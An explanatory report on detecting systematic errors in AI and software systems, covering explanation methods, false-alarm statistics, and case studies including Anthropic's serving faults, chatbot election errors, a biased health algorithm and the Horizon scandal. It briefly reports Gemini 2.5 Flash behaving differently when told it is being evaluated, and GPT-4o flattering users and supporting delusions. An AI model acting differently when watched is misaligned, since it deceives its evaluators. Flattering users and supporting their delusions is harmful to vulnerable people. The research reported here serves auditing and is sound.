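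A heat map can show that a model relies on a tag in the corner of an image, because the tag's position distinguishes it from other features. Heat maps are less useful when several features occupy the same place. Sani and colleagues applied LIME and SHAP to a network that classifies birds, and both methods mostly highlighted the bird. Neither showed whether the network was using the shape or the pattern of the wings, and more maps of the same kind would not have settled the question.

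A summary of individual explanations also omits whatever those explanations omit. The housing office's files show the same zero for callers with and without children, so callers with matching incomes get the same attributions, and no clustering method can separate them.

### Learning causes from inputs and outputs

Sani and colleagues use a causal search to tell causes from confounded associations without looking inside the model. It needs a large set of cases that people have annotated with understandable features, such as "curved beak". The search has three steps.

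1. Collect the model's output for every annotated case.
2. Run a search algorithm called FCI, which starts by linking every feature and the output to one another. It removes a link whenever the two things turn out to be statistically unrelated, either in general or among cases that are alike in other respects.
3. Use the pattern of missing links to work out the direction of the others. The only direction assumed from the start is that the output can't cause the features.

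The result is a diagram in which an arrow from a feature to the output means that the feature is a cause. An arrow with a head at each end means that something unrecorded influences both. If the data don't show which of these is true, the arrow begins with a small circle.

Sani and colleagues first tried this on 5,000 artificial images containing bars, circles and rectangles. They simulated a person who tends to respond when an image contains a vertical bar or a circle, and trained a neural network that predicted the response with 81% accuracy on new images. Rectangles had no effect on the response, but they were more common in images with circles or horizontal bars. The researchers then deleted circles from the list of features to imitate an analyst who has overlooked a cause.

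FCI correctly identified the vertical bar as a possible cause and gave the rectangle a two-headed arrow. We can reconstruct the reasoning from the set-up. If rectangles caused the response, horizontal bars would also affect it, because they make rectangles more likely. But among images that all have a vertical bar, or all lack one, horizontal bars are unrelated to the response. Rectangles are still related to it, so something missing from the list must influence both rectangles and the response. The diagram can't show that the missing factor is the circle, but it does show the analyst that she has left something out.

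The researchers then tested two networks trained on real images. One sorted birds into nine groups with about 87% accuracy, and each picture was annotated with 26 attributes. They repeated the search on 50 resampled versions of the data, and wing shape and wing pattern were the most stable causes. The other network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays with about 75% accuracy. The likely causes of its output were fluid around the lung, partial collapse of the lung and a radiologist's finding called infiltration, all relevant to pneumonia.

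Sani and colleagues find the X-ray result reassuring, but it is weak evidence for the method. Nobody knew what the network relied on, so they could only check whether the answer was plausible, and an analyst mostly needs such a method when the true answer is implausible. The data also consisted of only 239 images with seven annotated findings, and included no information about the scanner. Sani and colleagues suggest a better test for future work, in which researchers would produce realistic altered images, for instance with the fluid added or removed, and see whether the output changes.

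The procedure relies on several assumptions, including that causes don't cancel each other out so exactly that related things look unrelated, and that no feature's value completely determines another's. The housing office's data violates the second assumption, because every telephone application has zero recorded dependants. FCI isn't designed to handle this kind of link, which is the most important one in the example, so an analyst would have to notice it and deal with it before starting.

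### Describing differences in words

When the outputs are texts, a language model can propose a sentence describing how two sets of them differ, such as "answers in the first set contain more questions". The analyst needs only the two sets. In a simple version, the analyst shows the model some examples from each set and asks what distinguishes them, but the model can read only a limited number at once, and its answer can depend on which ones it is given.

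Newer methods use sparse autoencoders. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers that are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts each list into a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero. The nonzero entries tend to stand for recognisable concepts, such as "mentions of dogs". *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses one with about 61,500 labelled concepts. A language model wrote the labels after comparing phrases that triggered each concept with phrases that didn't.

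One method for comparing two sets of texts is to record which concepts occur in each text and subtract the concepts' frequencies in one set from those in the other. The 200 concepts with the largest differences are then relabelled, and a language model summarises them in at most ten sentences. Another language model judges whether each sentence is true of each text.

Jiang and colleagues first tried the method on sets of texts with known differences, such as film descriptions from different genres. They gave a proposed difference 1 point if it matched the real one, half a point if it was related and none otherwise. The average score was 0.75 for genre and 0.8 for tone. They then compared the answers of xAI's chatbot Grok-4 to 1,000 prompts with those of nine other leading models. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often and invited further conversation 46 points more often.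 Methods that used only language models cost two to eight times as much and found smaller differences on average.

They also looked for pairs of concepts that occur together unexpectedly. They hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The autoencoder method found the combinations, while a language model given the same task found them only in some runs, depending on the order of the texts.

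Jiang and colleagues used the method to compare the answers Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave to 2,000 programming problems with and without a hidden instruction stating that it was being evaluated. With the instruction, structured thinking was 19 percentage points more common in the answers, and formal definitions in an academic tone were 18 points more common. An analyst who noticed such a difference between a website and a developer interface might suspect that different hidden instructions caused it. But the method's sentences describe only the answers, so she would have to find the instructions herself.

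At the housing office, the same method could compare transcripts of calls that ended in wrong decisions with those that ended in right ones. It might well yield the factor "the caller mentions children", which the database never recorded and which would be very close to the cause.

Such sentences can also describe a confounder. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, cite a finding that talk of national parks helps predict an American politician's party. National parks aren't a partisan subject, but some states have far more public land than others. Their method therefore lets researchers name background factors and look for differences that hold within each group defined by those factors.

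They tested this on summaries of US Congress bills, divided into two sets with known differences in topic. The differences to recover concerned social policy, which they made rare in one set. They scored each method on held-out texts, where a score of 1 means the proposed sentences apply to exactly the same texts as the true ones. In the hardest test, a standard autoencoder method scored 0.23 and a language model on its own scored at most 0.09. A version that compared texts on the same topic and gave rare topics more weight scored 0.53.

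That version fails if a difference reverses between groups. For example, an app might give longer answers than a website to questions in English but shorter ones to questions in Spanish, making the average difference zero. Xu and colleagues have another method for such reversals, which estimates the difference separately for each group, but it did poorly when the relevant topics were rare. Both methods require the researcher to think of the background factor, so the national parks stay in the results unless someone names public land.

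The list of concepts also has gaps. The autoencoder that Jiang and colleagues used has room for 65,536 concepts, but they had no labels for about 4,000 of them. They think the company that made it may have removed many harmful concepts, which would make the list less useful for finding harmful outputs. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained from different random starting points often learn different concepts, so two analysts with the same texts might get different lists of possible factors.

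### False alarms

Automated searches test so many possibilities that some will look suspicious by chance. A table with 20 attributes of 10 values each has 200 single conditions, such as "applied by telephone", and 19,000 pairs of conditions (190 ways to choose two attributes, times 100 combinations of values). If the test for a raised error rate gives a false alarm 1% of the time, a search of a system with no real patterns will flag about 2 single conditions and 190 pairs.

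The usual protection is to set aside some of the data before the search and use it to check what the search finds. Suppose that 10 of the 19,000 pairs really have a higher error rate, and the test detects a real difference 80% of the time in both the search and the check.

| Stage | Real patterns left | False patterns left |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 10 | 18,990 |
| After the search | 8 | 190 |
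| After the check on new data | 6 | 2 |

The check raises the share of candidate patterns that are real from about 4% to about three-quarters, but by then four of the ten real patterns have been lost. Splitting the data also leaves fewer cases for each test, which makes real patterns harder to detect.

The check fails if the analyst keeps adjusting her conditions until they pass, because she is then searching the reserved data too. The two parts of the data must also be independent. If a commuter's Monday card payments are in one part and her Tuesday payments are in the other, a coincidental pattern in her habits would show up in both and seem to be confirmed.

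Analysts can also make the test stricter. A result's p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the condition had nothing to do with the errors. The Bonferroni correction sets the cutoff for each p-value by dividing the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of tests. To keep that chance below 5% over 19,000 pairs, analysts accept a pair only if its p-value is below about 1 in 380,000.

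The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false findings instead of trying to avoid them altogether. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With L tests and an acceptable share q, it finds the largest rank r whose p-value is at most

q × r / L

and keeps every result up to that rank. If an analyst tests 19,000 pairs and accepts that a tenth of her findings may be false, the tenth result on the list passes with a p-value of 1 in 19,000, a limit twenty times higher than Bonferroni's.

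Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, show how much these precautions can matter. They looked for patterns in the errors of Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, on questions from the public benchmark LongBench v2. In one analysis, they tested 34 properties of the questions, and for 20 of them the error rates with and without the property differed by at least 10 percentage points. Only one of the 20 had a p-value below 5%, and none passed the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For that one property, the difference was 36 points in the search but only 5 points in the reserved questions. Such shrinkage is typical when someone picks the most striking result from many, because chance has probably exaggerated that result.

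The researchers propose their own procedure, JANUS, which shuffles the properties among the questions to see how large a difference chance can produce. A property passes only if its difference is large by that standard and holds up in the reserved data. In a test with 160 questions about linked tables, JANUS correctly found that Claude failed more often when it had to look up several tables in turn (65% of the time) than when one was enough (7.5%). But JANUS had no advantage over the older methods. When the researchers shuffled the LongBench errors so that no real pattern remained, JANUS still reported one 8.5% of the time, while Benjamini–Hochberg with the same final check did so 1.4% of the time.

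Small samples were a bigger problem than false alarms. In simulations of audits this size, with about 115 to 160 questions, JANUS detected a real difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. It detected differences in about 80% of trials only when they reached 36 or 37 points in two of the three set-ups, and 46 or 47 in the other. Repantis and colleagues therefore warn that errors may not be random even when an audit confirms nothing. At the housing office, the missing question raised the error rate for callers with dependants by 37.5 points, but an audit of 150 applications could still have missed this effect because only about 12 would have come from those callers.

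Larger samples make it much easier to test many conditions at once. Bailis and colleagues give the example of a condition with a risk ratio of 5 that applies to 1% of 10 million records. The true ratio very probably lies between 3.93 and 6.07. After a Bonferroni correction for 10 million tests, the range widens only to between 3.80 and 6.20. With 1,000 records, the same correction gives a range from 0 to 106 million, which is too wide to be useful. A bank with millions of payments can therefore search widely, but a small council office should probably test a short list of factors that its staff have chosen with care.

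### Factors that nobody recorded

Neither reserved data nor a stricter test can reveal a factor that is missing from the records. Suppose the housing office never noted how people applied, and searched the rest of its data for conditions linked to wrong rejections. It would find the higher error rate among over-65s that misled the charity, and an error rate among the 6,800 applicants with no recorded dependants that is 1.9 times that of the others. Both differences are real and, in 10,000 applications, large enough to pass the check on new data and the Bonferroni correction for 19,000 tests. The office might spend months reviewing its rules on pensions because of these results.

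The other methods would do no better. Combined attributions cover only the inputs that somebody included. A language model can describe only what appears in the texts, so it would need the recordings of the calls. FCI may sometimes indicate that an unrecorded cause exists, as it did with the circles, but someone still has to guess what it is. Repantis and colleagues say JANUS has the same limit, since it can't recover a kind of failure that nobody proposed. With paired testing, an auditor can get around the missing records by creating new applications, but she would first have to think of varying the channel.

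An organisation that wants to explain patterns therefore has to record the circumstances of each use as well as the inputs to the model. The housing office needs to record the channel, the script and software versions, the clerk or call centre, and whether a zero came from the applicant or from a default. The bank needs to keep the type of ticket machine along with the country code. For a chatbot, the organisation needs to keep the hidden instructions that were in force when it gave an answer.

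Recording too much has drawbacks. Details about clerks and callers can be sensitive, and every extra column can add false alarms, though the increase is small. Adding a twenty-first attribute with ten values to the earlier table creates 10 more single conditions and 2,000 more pairs, or about 20 more false alarms before any check. Storage is also cheap. Cambridge Mobile Telematics already kept all the data it needed to detect its faults but lacked a quick way to search it.

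Someone also has to include the channel column in the search. In MacroBase, the user chooses the attributes, and a user who considers the channel an administrative detail may leave it out even when it is on file. If the office never recorded the channel, staff can start now, but they can't separate last year's callers from everyone else unless another record, such as the telephone bill, shows who called.

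## Real faults that showed only across many uses

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude began to complain that its answers had become worse. Anthropic found three faults, all in the equipment and software that run its models. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, explains how the faults arose and why the company's engineers took weeks to find them.

### Requests that went to the wrong servers

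Some users saw a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer, or an obvious syntax error in code. Others got poorer answers than usual, which also happens when nothing is wrong. A user could compare a bad answer only with her own earlier conversations. The same request might have gotten a good answer from a different server, but she couldn't tell which server had handled it.

At first Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from the normal variation in feedback. By late August the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and the company opened an investigation. One of the faults sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. The share of requests affected varied by date and by whether people used Claude directly or through Amazon's or Google's cloud platform.

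| Requests to Sonnet 4 | Share sent to the wrong servers |
|---|---|
| When the fault began, 5 August | 0.8% |
| Worst hour, 31 August | 16% |
| Amazon's platform, at its peak | 0.18% |
| Google's platform, 27 August to 16 September | Less than 0.0004% |

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Even if each message had only a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, independent of the others, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of being affected. But the messages weren't independent, because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the server that had handled the first. Some users therefore got a run of bad answers while others got none, and their reports contradicted each other.

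Anthropic had configured the wrong servers for a forthcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers. This accidentally sent many more ordinary requests to the wrong servers, and complaints jumped that day. The change only enlarged a fault that was already more than three weeks old, but anyone looking for the cause by date might have blamed it.

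The other two faults affected TPUs, a type of chip that Google designs for AI. Claude writes by giving each possible next token a probability and choosing among the likelier ones. A wrong setting, introduced on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that hardly ever belong in the text, which is how the Thai greeting appeared. The other fault was in the compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for the chips. To save time, the chips used an approximate method to find the likelier tokens, and for some models and workloads it returned completely wrong results. Engineers had unknowingly hidden this problem in December 2024 with a workaround for a related one. They removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the root cause of the related problem. Whether the fault then appeared could depend on which operations ran before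 it, or even on whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic tests its systems with benchmarks, spot checks and small trial groups, but none of these caught the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the benchmarks didn't show the decline that users noticed. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The faults were probably also harder to detect because they affected only a small share of requests. Suppose the right servers answer 90% of a 1,000-question test correctly and the wrong ones 60%. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the expected score drops from 90% to 89.76%, while chance alone typically moves the score by about one point. If 16% do, the expected score drops to 85.2%. The test would reveal that larger drop only if it ran during the hours when that many requests were misrouted and sent its questions along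 the same route as users' requests. Anthropic has since decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

The evidence is strongest for the compiler fault. Engineers wrote a short piece of code that gave wrong results on TPUs and right results on ordinary processors, with the chip as the only difference. They confirmed that the fault had affected the model Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, they relied on user reports that fitted the same explanation. They could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but undid the change there as well to be safe.

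The evidence confirming the misrouting is the routing records and the correction, which Anthropic began to install on 4 September. On 12 September, Anthropic announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the root causes and could see no ongoing issues. It closed the incident five days later, while it was still installing the correction on Amazon's platform. It has not published error rates from before and after each repair. Because the repairs overlapped, a fall in complaints could not have shown the effect of each one.

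### Wrong answers about voting

Anthropic was also involved in a dispute about whether a channel had caused errors. NPR (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, shortly before the US midterm elections, 14% of the chatbots' answers about the practicalities of voting were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

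A voter who asks for a registration deadline gets one date. If it is wrong, she may not be able to tell from the answer, and she is even less likely to learn whether other people got the right date. The testers could see a pattern because they asked many questions and checked the answers.

Anthropic responded that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had gotten similar results on the website. If the nonprofit is right, the use of the developer interface explains little or none of what the test found.

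Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since it had described some of these safeguards months earlier. According to *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the website adds standing instructions on political neutrality to every conversation. It also shows a banner that directs people with questions about voting to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service with current information. Claude can also search the web if search is enabled, and in the developer interface the developer decides whether to enable it.

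Search is the safeguard most likely to prevent an outdated answer. In April, when Anthropic tried more than 600 questions about the midterms with search available, two of its models searched 92% and 95% of the time. If Claude searched about as often in October, answers without a search could account for errors in at most 8% of the website's answers, well short of a third. So if the website did as badly as the testers say, most of its errors came from answers for which Claude had searched, perhaps because it found old pages.

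Research on other subjects doesn't settle whether chatbots answer better on their websites or through the developer interface. Wang and colleagues found lower accuracy on the websites for all seven systems they tested, whereas Anthropic's explanation requires higher accuracy there. But the researchers had turned web search off or told the model not to use it, and the direction of the difference varied between tests. On questions about social bias, for instance, one version of ChatGPT scored 93.9% on the website and 91.5% through the developer interface.

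Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a larger difference, which changed direction between models. They had a language model play users who believed conspiracy theories or showed signs of psychosis, in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each, and graded ChatGPT's replies. The older GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, through the developer interface as on the website. It also referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the website. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse on the website. When they tested the same developer interface again two months later, its behaviour had reversed.

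A test that would settle the voting dispute therefore has to compare the channels at the same time, with the same model:

1. Choose questions whose answers election offices can confirm.
2. Send each question, within seconds, to the website with its normal settings, to the developer interface with the settings of the original test, and to the developer interface with web search and the website's instructions added.
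3. Repeat every question several times in fresh conversations, to measure how much the answers vary within one channel.
4. Have people who don't know which channel an answer came from mark it.

If the original test was right about the developer interface, the wrong answers should come out roughly like this:

| Channel | If missing safeguards caused the errors | If they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Few | About a third |
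| Developer interface, original settings | About a third | About a third |
| Developer interface, safeguards added | Few | About a third |

If the website did well but adding the safeguards to the developer interface made no difference, some other feature of the website would have to be the cause. Language could also affect the results, so it would have to stay the same throughout. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) evaluates both the accuracy of chatbots' election answers and the gaps between languages.

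The test would need to be fairly large. If 33 of 100 answers were wrong in each channel, the true error rates could still differ by about 13 percentage points in either direction. With 1,000 answers per channel, the margin would shrink to about 4 points, and using the same questions in both would narrow it further. "Comparable" results on the website are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many answers were tested. The testers may be able to start with the answers they already have, because only part of their test used the developer interface. They could compare the error rates of the two parts if the questions were similar.

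They would also have to decide whether to mark Claude's text or the whole screen. A wrong deadline next to a link to TurboVote is still wrong, but the voter has a better chance of finding the right one.

Even if the website clearly did better, that would not make the original result false. Many people use Claude through apps that other companies build on the developer interface, where the safeguards may really be missing. Testers have known about this problem for some time. In January 2024, about 50 experts rated five AI models' answers to common election questions and judged half the answers inaccurate. The organisers explained in the Las Vegas Sun that they had used developer interfaces, which don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites.

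### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Many US hospitals run programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and easier access to appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals often use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one such algorithm at a large teaching hospital. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score based on insurance records, and its makers had left race out of the inputs. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration by the programme, and the hospital asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

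The people this algorithm passed over had even less information than Claude's users, because they hadn't applied for anything and so received no refusal. If a patient had learned her score and asked about it, the hospital could have truthfully told her that her past treatment and bills pointed to moderate costs in the coming year.

The researchers used diagnoses and laboratory results from the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients to compare the health of patients with the same score. Among those at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%.

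The algorithm was built to predict cost, and an auditor who checked only those predictions would have found little wrong, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. The fault lay in using cost as a measure of need. The health system spent on average $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including practical barriers such as transport and time off work, and less trust between Black patients and their doctors. Because the health system had spent less on their care, the algorithm treated Black patients as healthier than they were.

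In a nearly ideal test of this explanation, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients and inputs and changed only what each model predicted. Among patients in the top 3% of scores, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% were Black when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The third model, which predicted avoidable costs such as those from emergency visits, fell in between.

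The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a new target that combined predicted cost with predicted health, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The hospital's doctors saw patients individually and could take their circumstances into account, but this corrected very little. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled the same share of patients at each score but picked them at random, the figure would have been 18.3%.

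The paper didn't name the product, but journalists identified it as Impact Pro, from the UnitedHealth subsidiary Optum. In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth to either show that the algorithm didn't discriminate or stop using it. Obermeyer and several co-authors found the same kind of mistake in other health software, and in 2021 they published a guide to help organisations check whether their algorithms predict what they are meant to. A 2024 federal rule forbids health providers that receive federal funds from discriminating through such tools, and requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age. But this algorithm's main fault was in what it was designed to predict, so a search for algorithms that use race would have missed it.

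### Shortfalls in Post Office accounts

Sub-postmasters run most of Britain's post offices under contract. From 1999 they had to do their accounts on Horizon, a computer system from the technology company Fujitsu. At the end of an accounting period, a sub-postmaster might find that the branch held less cash than Horizon showed. The Post Office treated such shortfalls as real and held the sub-postmaster liable for them.

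Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in Hampshire, has described how a £2,000 shortfall doubled while she was following the helpline's instructions. Like many others, she said the Post Office told her that nobody else had this problem. If that had been true, it would have been strong evidence against a software fault. A shortfall at one branch could come from theft, a mistake at the counter or the software, and the software would be the least likely cause if thousands of other branches were using it without trouble. Sub-postmasters could hardly check the claim, because they had no access to other branches' accounts.

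The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that sub-postmasters began to complain about false data almost as soon as Horizon arrived, and that the complaints continued for as long as its first two versions were in use. The people affected slowly compared their cases themselves. In 2009 the magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven of them, and sub-postmasters founded a campaign group, the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance. About 555 claimants eventually took the Post Office to court.

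One other complaint was enough to disprove the claim that nobody else had the problem. But even 555 complaints could not show that the software was to blame, because people whose accounts balanced had no reason to join the lawsuit. The court needed evidence about the system itself to decide that.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry attributes the false figures to "bugs, errors and defects" that sometimes created losses or gains that existed only in the accounts. One bug came to light in 2015 at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, which also served customers at a separate outreach location. When staff recorded a cash delivery there, the screen could stay open after they pressed Enter, and each further press recorded the same delivery again. An £8,000 delivery went into the accounts four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu then searched its records for cash deliveries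 with duplicate numbers and found 112 in five years. The Post Office or the branches had already corrected most of them, one at a time.

The High Court confirmed the faults in 2019. The claimants' expert examined Fujitsu's internal records, including its log of known errors, and Mr Justice Fraser accepted the claimants' main contentions in two judgments. The Post Office had used Horizon data to prosecute people in England and Wales until 2013, and prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland had used it too. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office wrongly held many thousands responsible for losses that never happened. The inquiry considers an accurate count almost impossible, but in mid-2025 about 10,000 people were eligible to claim compensation.

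It also found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could produce false losses. Some Post Office employees, including senior staff, knew or should have known that the first version could make such errors, yet the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

The inquiry has promised to set out the evidence for these findings in later volumes. Its chair wrote in July that the five remaining volumes were still some months from completion and would appear together (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). In mid-November, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's website still listed only the first volume. There is no serious doubt that the faults existed, but the inquiry has yet to publish its full account of who knew about them and when.

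### Which causes were channels, and who had the records

| Case | Was an access channel responsible? | Who had the records needed to see the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's servers | Partly | Anthropic |
| Voting answers | Disputed | The testers, for the answers; Anthropic, for the safeguards |
| Health algorithm | No | The hospital and the manufacturer |
| Horizon | Mostly not | Fujitsu and the Post Office |

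At Anthropic, the channel would have been an excellent clue. The misrouting was much rarer on Amazon's and Google's platforms, and the other two faults did not occur there, so comparing the quality of answers by platform could have directed engineers to Anthropic's own servers. As with the housing office's telephone line, though, the channel mattered only because of what happened to requests sent through it. Telling everyone to use another platform would have left the faults in place.

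A column recording the channel would have been useless at the hospital, because the algorithm scored everyone in the same way. Unequal access to medical care, rather than to the algorithm, was part of the cause. Horizon was mostly similar, since every branch had to use it. The Dalmellington bug is a partial exception, because it depended on staff recording cash at an outreach location.

Each case also required a measure of the right answer that was independent of the suspect system. The hospital had laboratory results, and the voting test had official election information. The Post Office had the cash that sub-postmasters counted, but whenever the cash and the computer disagreed, it believed the computer, so it treated every software error as further evidence of theft or carelessness.

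Complaints helped expose the faults in Claude and Horizon because users could see that something was wrong. Complaints couldn't have exposed the fault in the health algorithm, because its victims didn't know they had been considered. Outside researchers found that fault because they had detailed hospital records. All four patterns were eventually found, so they were probably easier to detect than those that are still unknown.

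An organisation that has the records may still not look for a pattern or tell anyone about it. Anthropic had the routing data from the start but took weeks to connect it with the complaints, and then published what it found. In 2010, Fujitsu and Post Office staff met to discuss a Horizon bug that they thought had affected about 40 branches. The risks listed in the meeting notes included branches losing confidence in Horizon if the bug became widely known, and blaming the system for later discrepancies. The Post Office went on prosecuting sub-postmasters for another three years.

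## Whether explanations help people notice systematic faults

Sub-postmasters could see that something was wrong with their accounts, but it took them years to establish that the software was to blame and longer to make the Post Office act. Noticing that something is wrong, naming the right cause and acting correctly are separate achievements. A clerk at the housing office might notice that too many parents are rejected but blame their incomes. Another might overturn a wrong rejection out of sympathy, without suspecting a fault. Experiments on explanations often measure only one of these outcomes, and readers can easily mistake the result for evidence about the other two.

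### Doctors who receive bad advice

US regulators have hoped that doctors would use explanations to catch a model's mistakes. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. The participants read about patients whose breathing had failed and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with ratings from a reasonably accurate model and three with ratings from a deliberately biased one. About half the participants also saw heat maps of the X-ray areas that had most influenced each rating.

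The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that rated pneumonia as likely whenever a patient was 80 or older. The model's heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, so they showed the fault about as clearly as a heat map can.

Without AI, the participants' diagnoses were 73% accurate. The table gives the change from that level in percentage points.

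| Model | Ratings only | Ratings and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model, but this gain may be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Heat maps therefore probably don't undo the harm, but the experiment doesn't rule out that they undo more than half of it.

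The study also can't show where people went wrong, because its main outcome was diagnostic accuracy. Some participants may have found the highlighted bones odd and trusted the rating anyway, while others may not have known that such a fault was possible. According to *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, two-thirds were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. The study ran between April 2022 and January 2023, and doctors may well know more about this now. But each participant saw only three biased ratings. The housing inspector also had only three cases when she picked three callers, but she knew which fault she was looking for.

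Other medical experiments have also found little benefit. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* describes a test in which clinicians identified genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the average score fell by 0.205 among clinicians who saw explanations and by 0.213 among those who saw only the suggestion. When the suggestion was right, scores rose slightly less among clinicians who saw explanations, though that difference may be due to chance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, reports that 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was too small to distinguish from chance.

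Sepsis treatment has no agreed right answer, so researchers have measured how far advice changes doctors' prescriptions. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. An AI's recommendation shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour compared with doctors who saw no advice, and by 85 when it came with a list of the most important inputs. The explanation made no clear difference, and the doctors' ratings of its usefulness didn't predict how closely they followed the advice.

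Nagendran and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments with deliberately wrong advice. In one, only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with an AI about a skin problem. In the other, on psychiatric medication, explanations did not stop clinicians from following poor recommendations.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), a later study by the same team, used eye-tracking glasses to record where 19 intensive-care doctors looked while they treated a mannequin in a simulated ward. A screen showed them a safe or an unsafe recommendation, along with four explanations. They looked at the screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, so they probably noticed that something was wrong. But nearly all the extra looks went to the recommendation. Looks at an explanation rose only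 from 75 to 94 on average, which could be chance in such a small group.

The doctors' final doses were also much further from the unsafe vasopressor doses than from the safe ones. They probably recognised the dangerous doses from their medical training. Every doctor saw the explanations, though, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse without them. Medical training is less help with a fault like the one in the pneumonia model, because pneumonia is a plausible diagnosis for an 80-year-old. The housing office's letters are plausible too, since many people do earn too much to qualify.

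### When nobody has said what to look for

Researchers call a misleading clue, like the photographer's tag in the horse pictures, a spurious signal. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied whether people could discover one that nobody had told them about. They trained models on pictures, adding a text tag, stripes or a blurred background only to those in one category. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other pictures made it choose that category more than 85% of the time.

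The explanations tested were heat maps, concept tests and lists of the training examples that most influenced an output. A concept test measures how strongly an output depends on a feature the user chooses, such as a tag.

Because the researchers had planted the signals, they knew what a correct heat map should look like. On a scale where 1 means identical to the correct map, four heat-map methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for tags on X-rays of hands, but only between 0.13 and 0.21 for blur. The methods also tended to highlight a tag when the model did not use it, so a user checking for tags might reject a sound model.

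The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to assess models that identify dog breeds. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some knew that there might be spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
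|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

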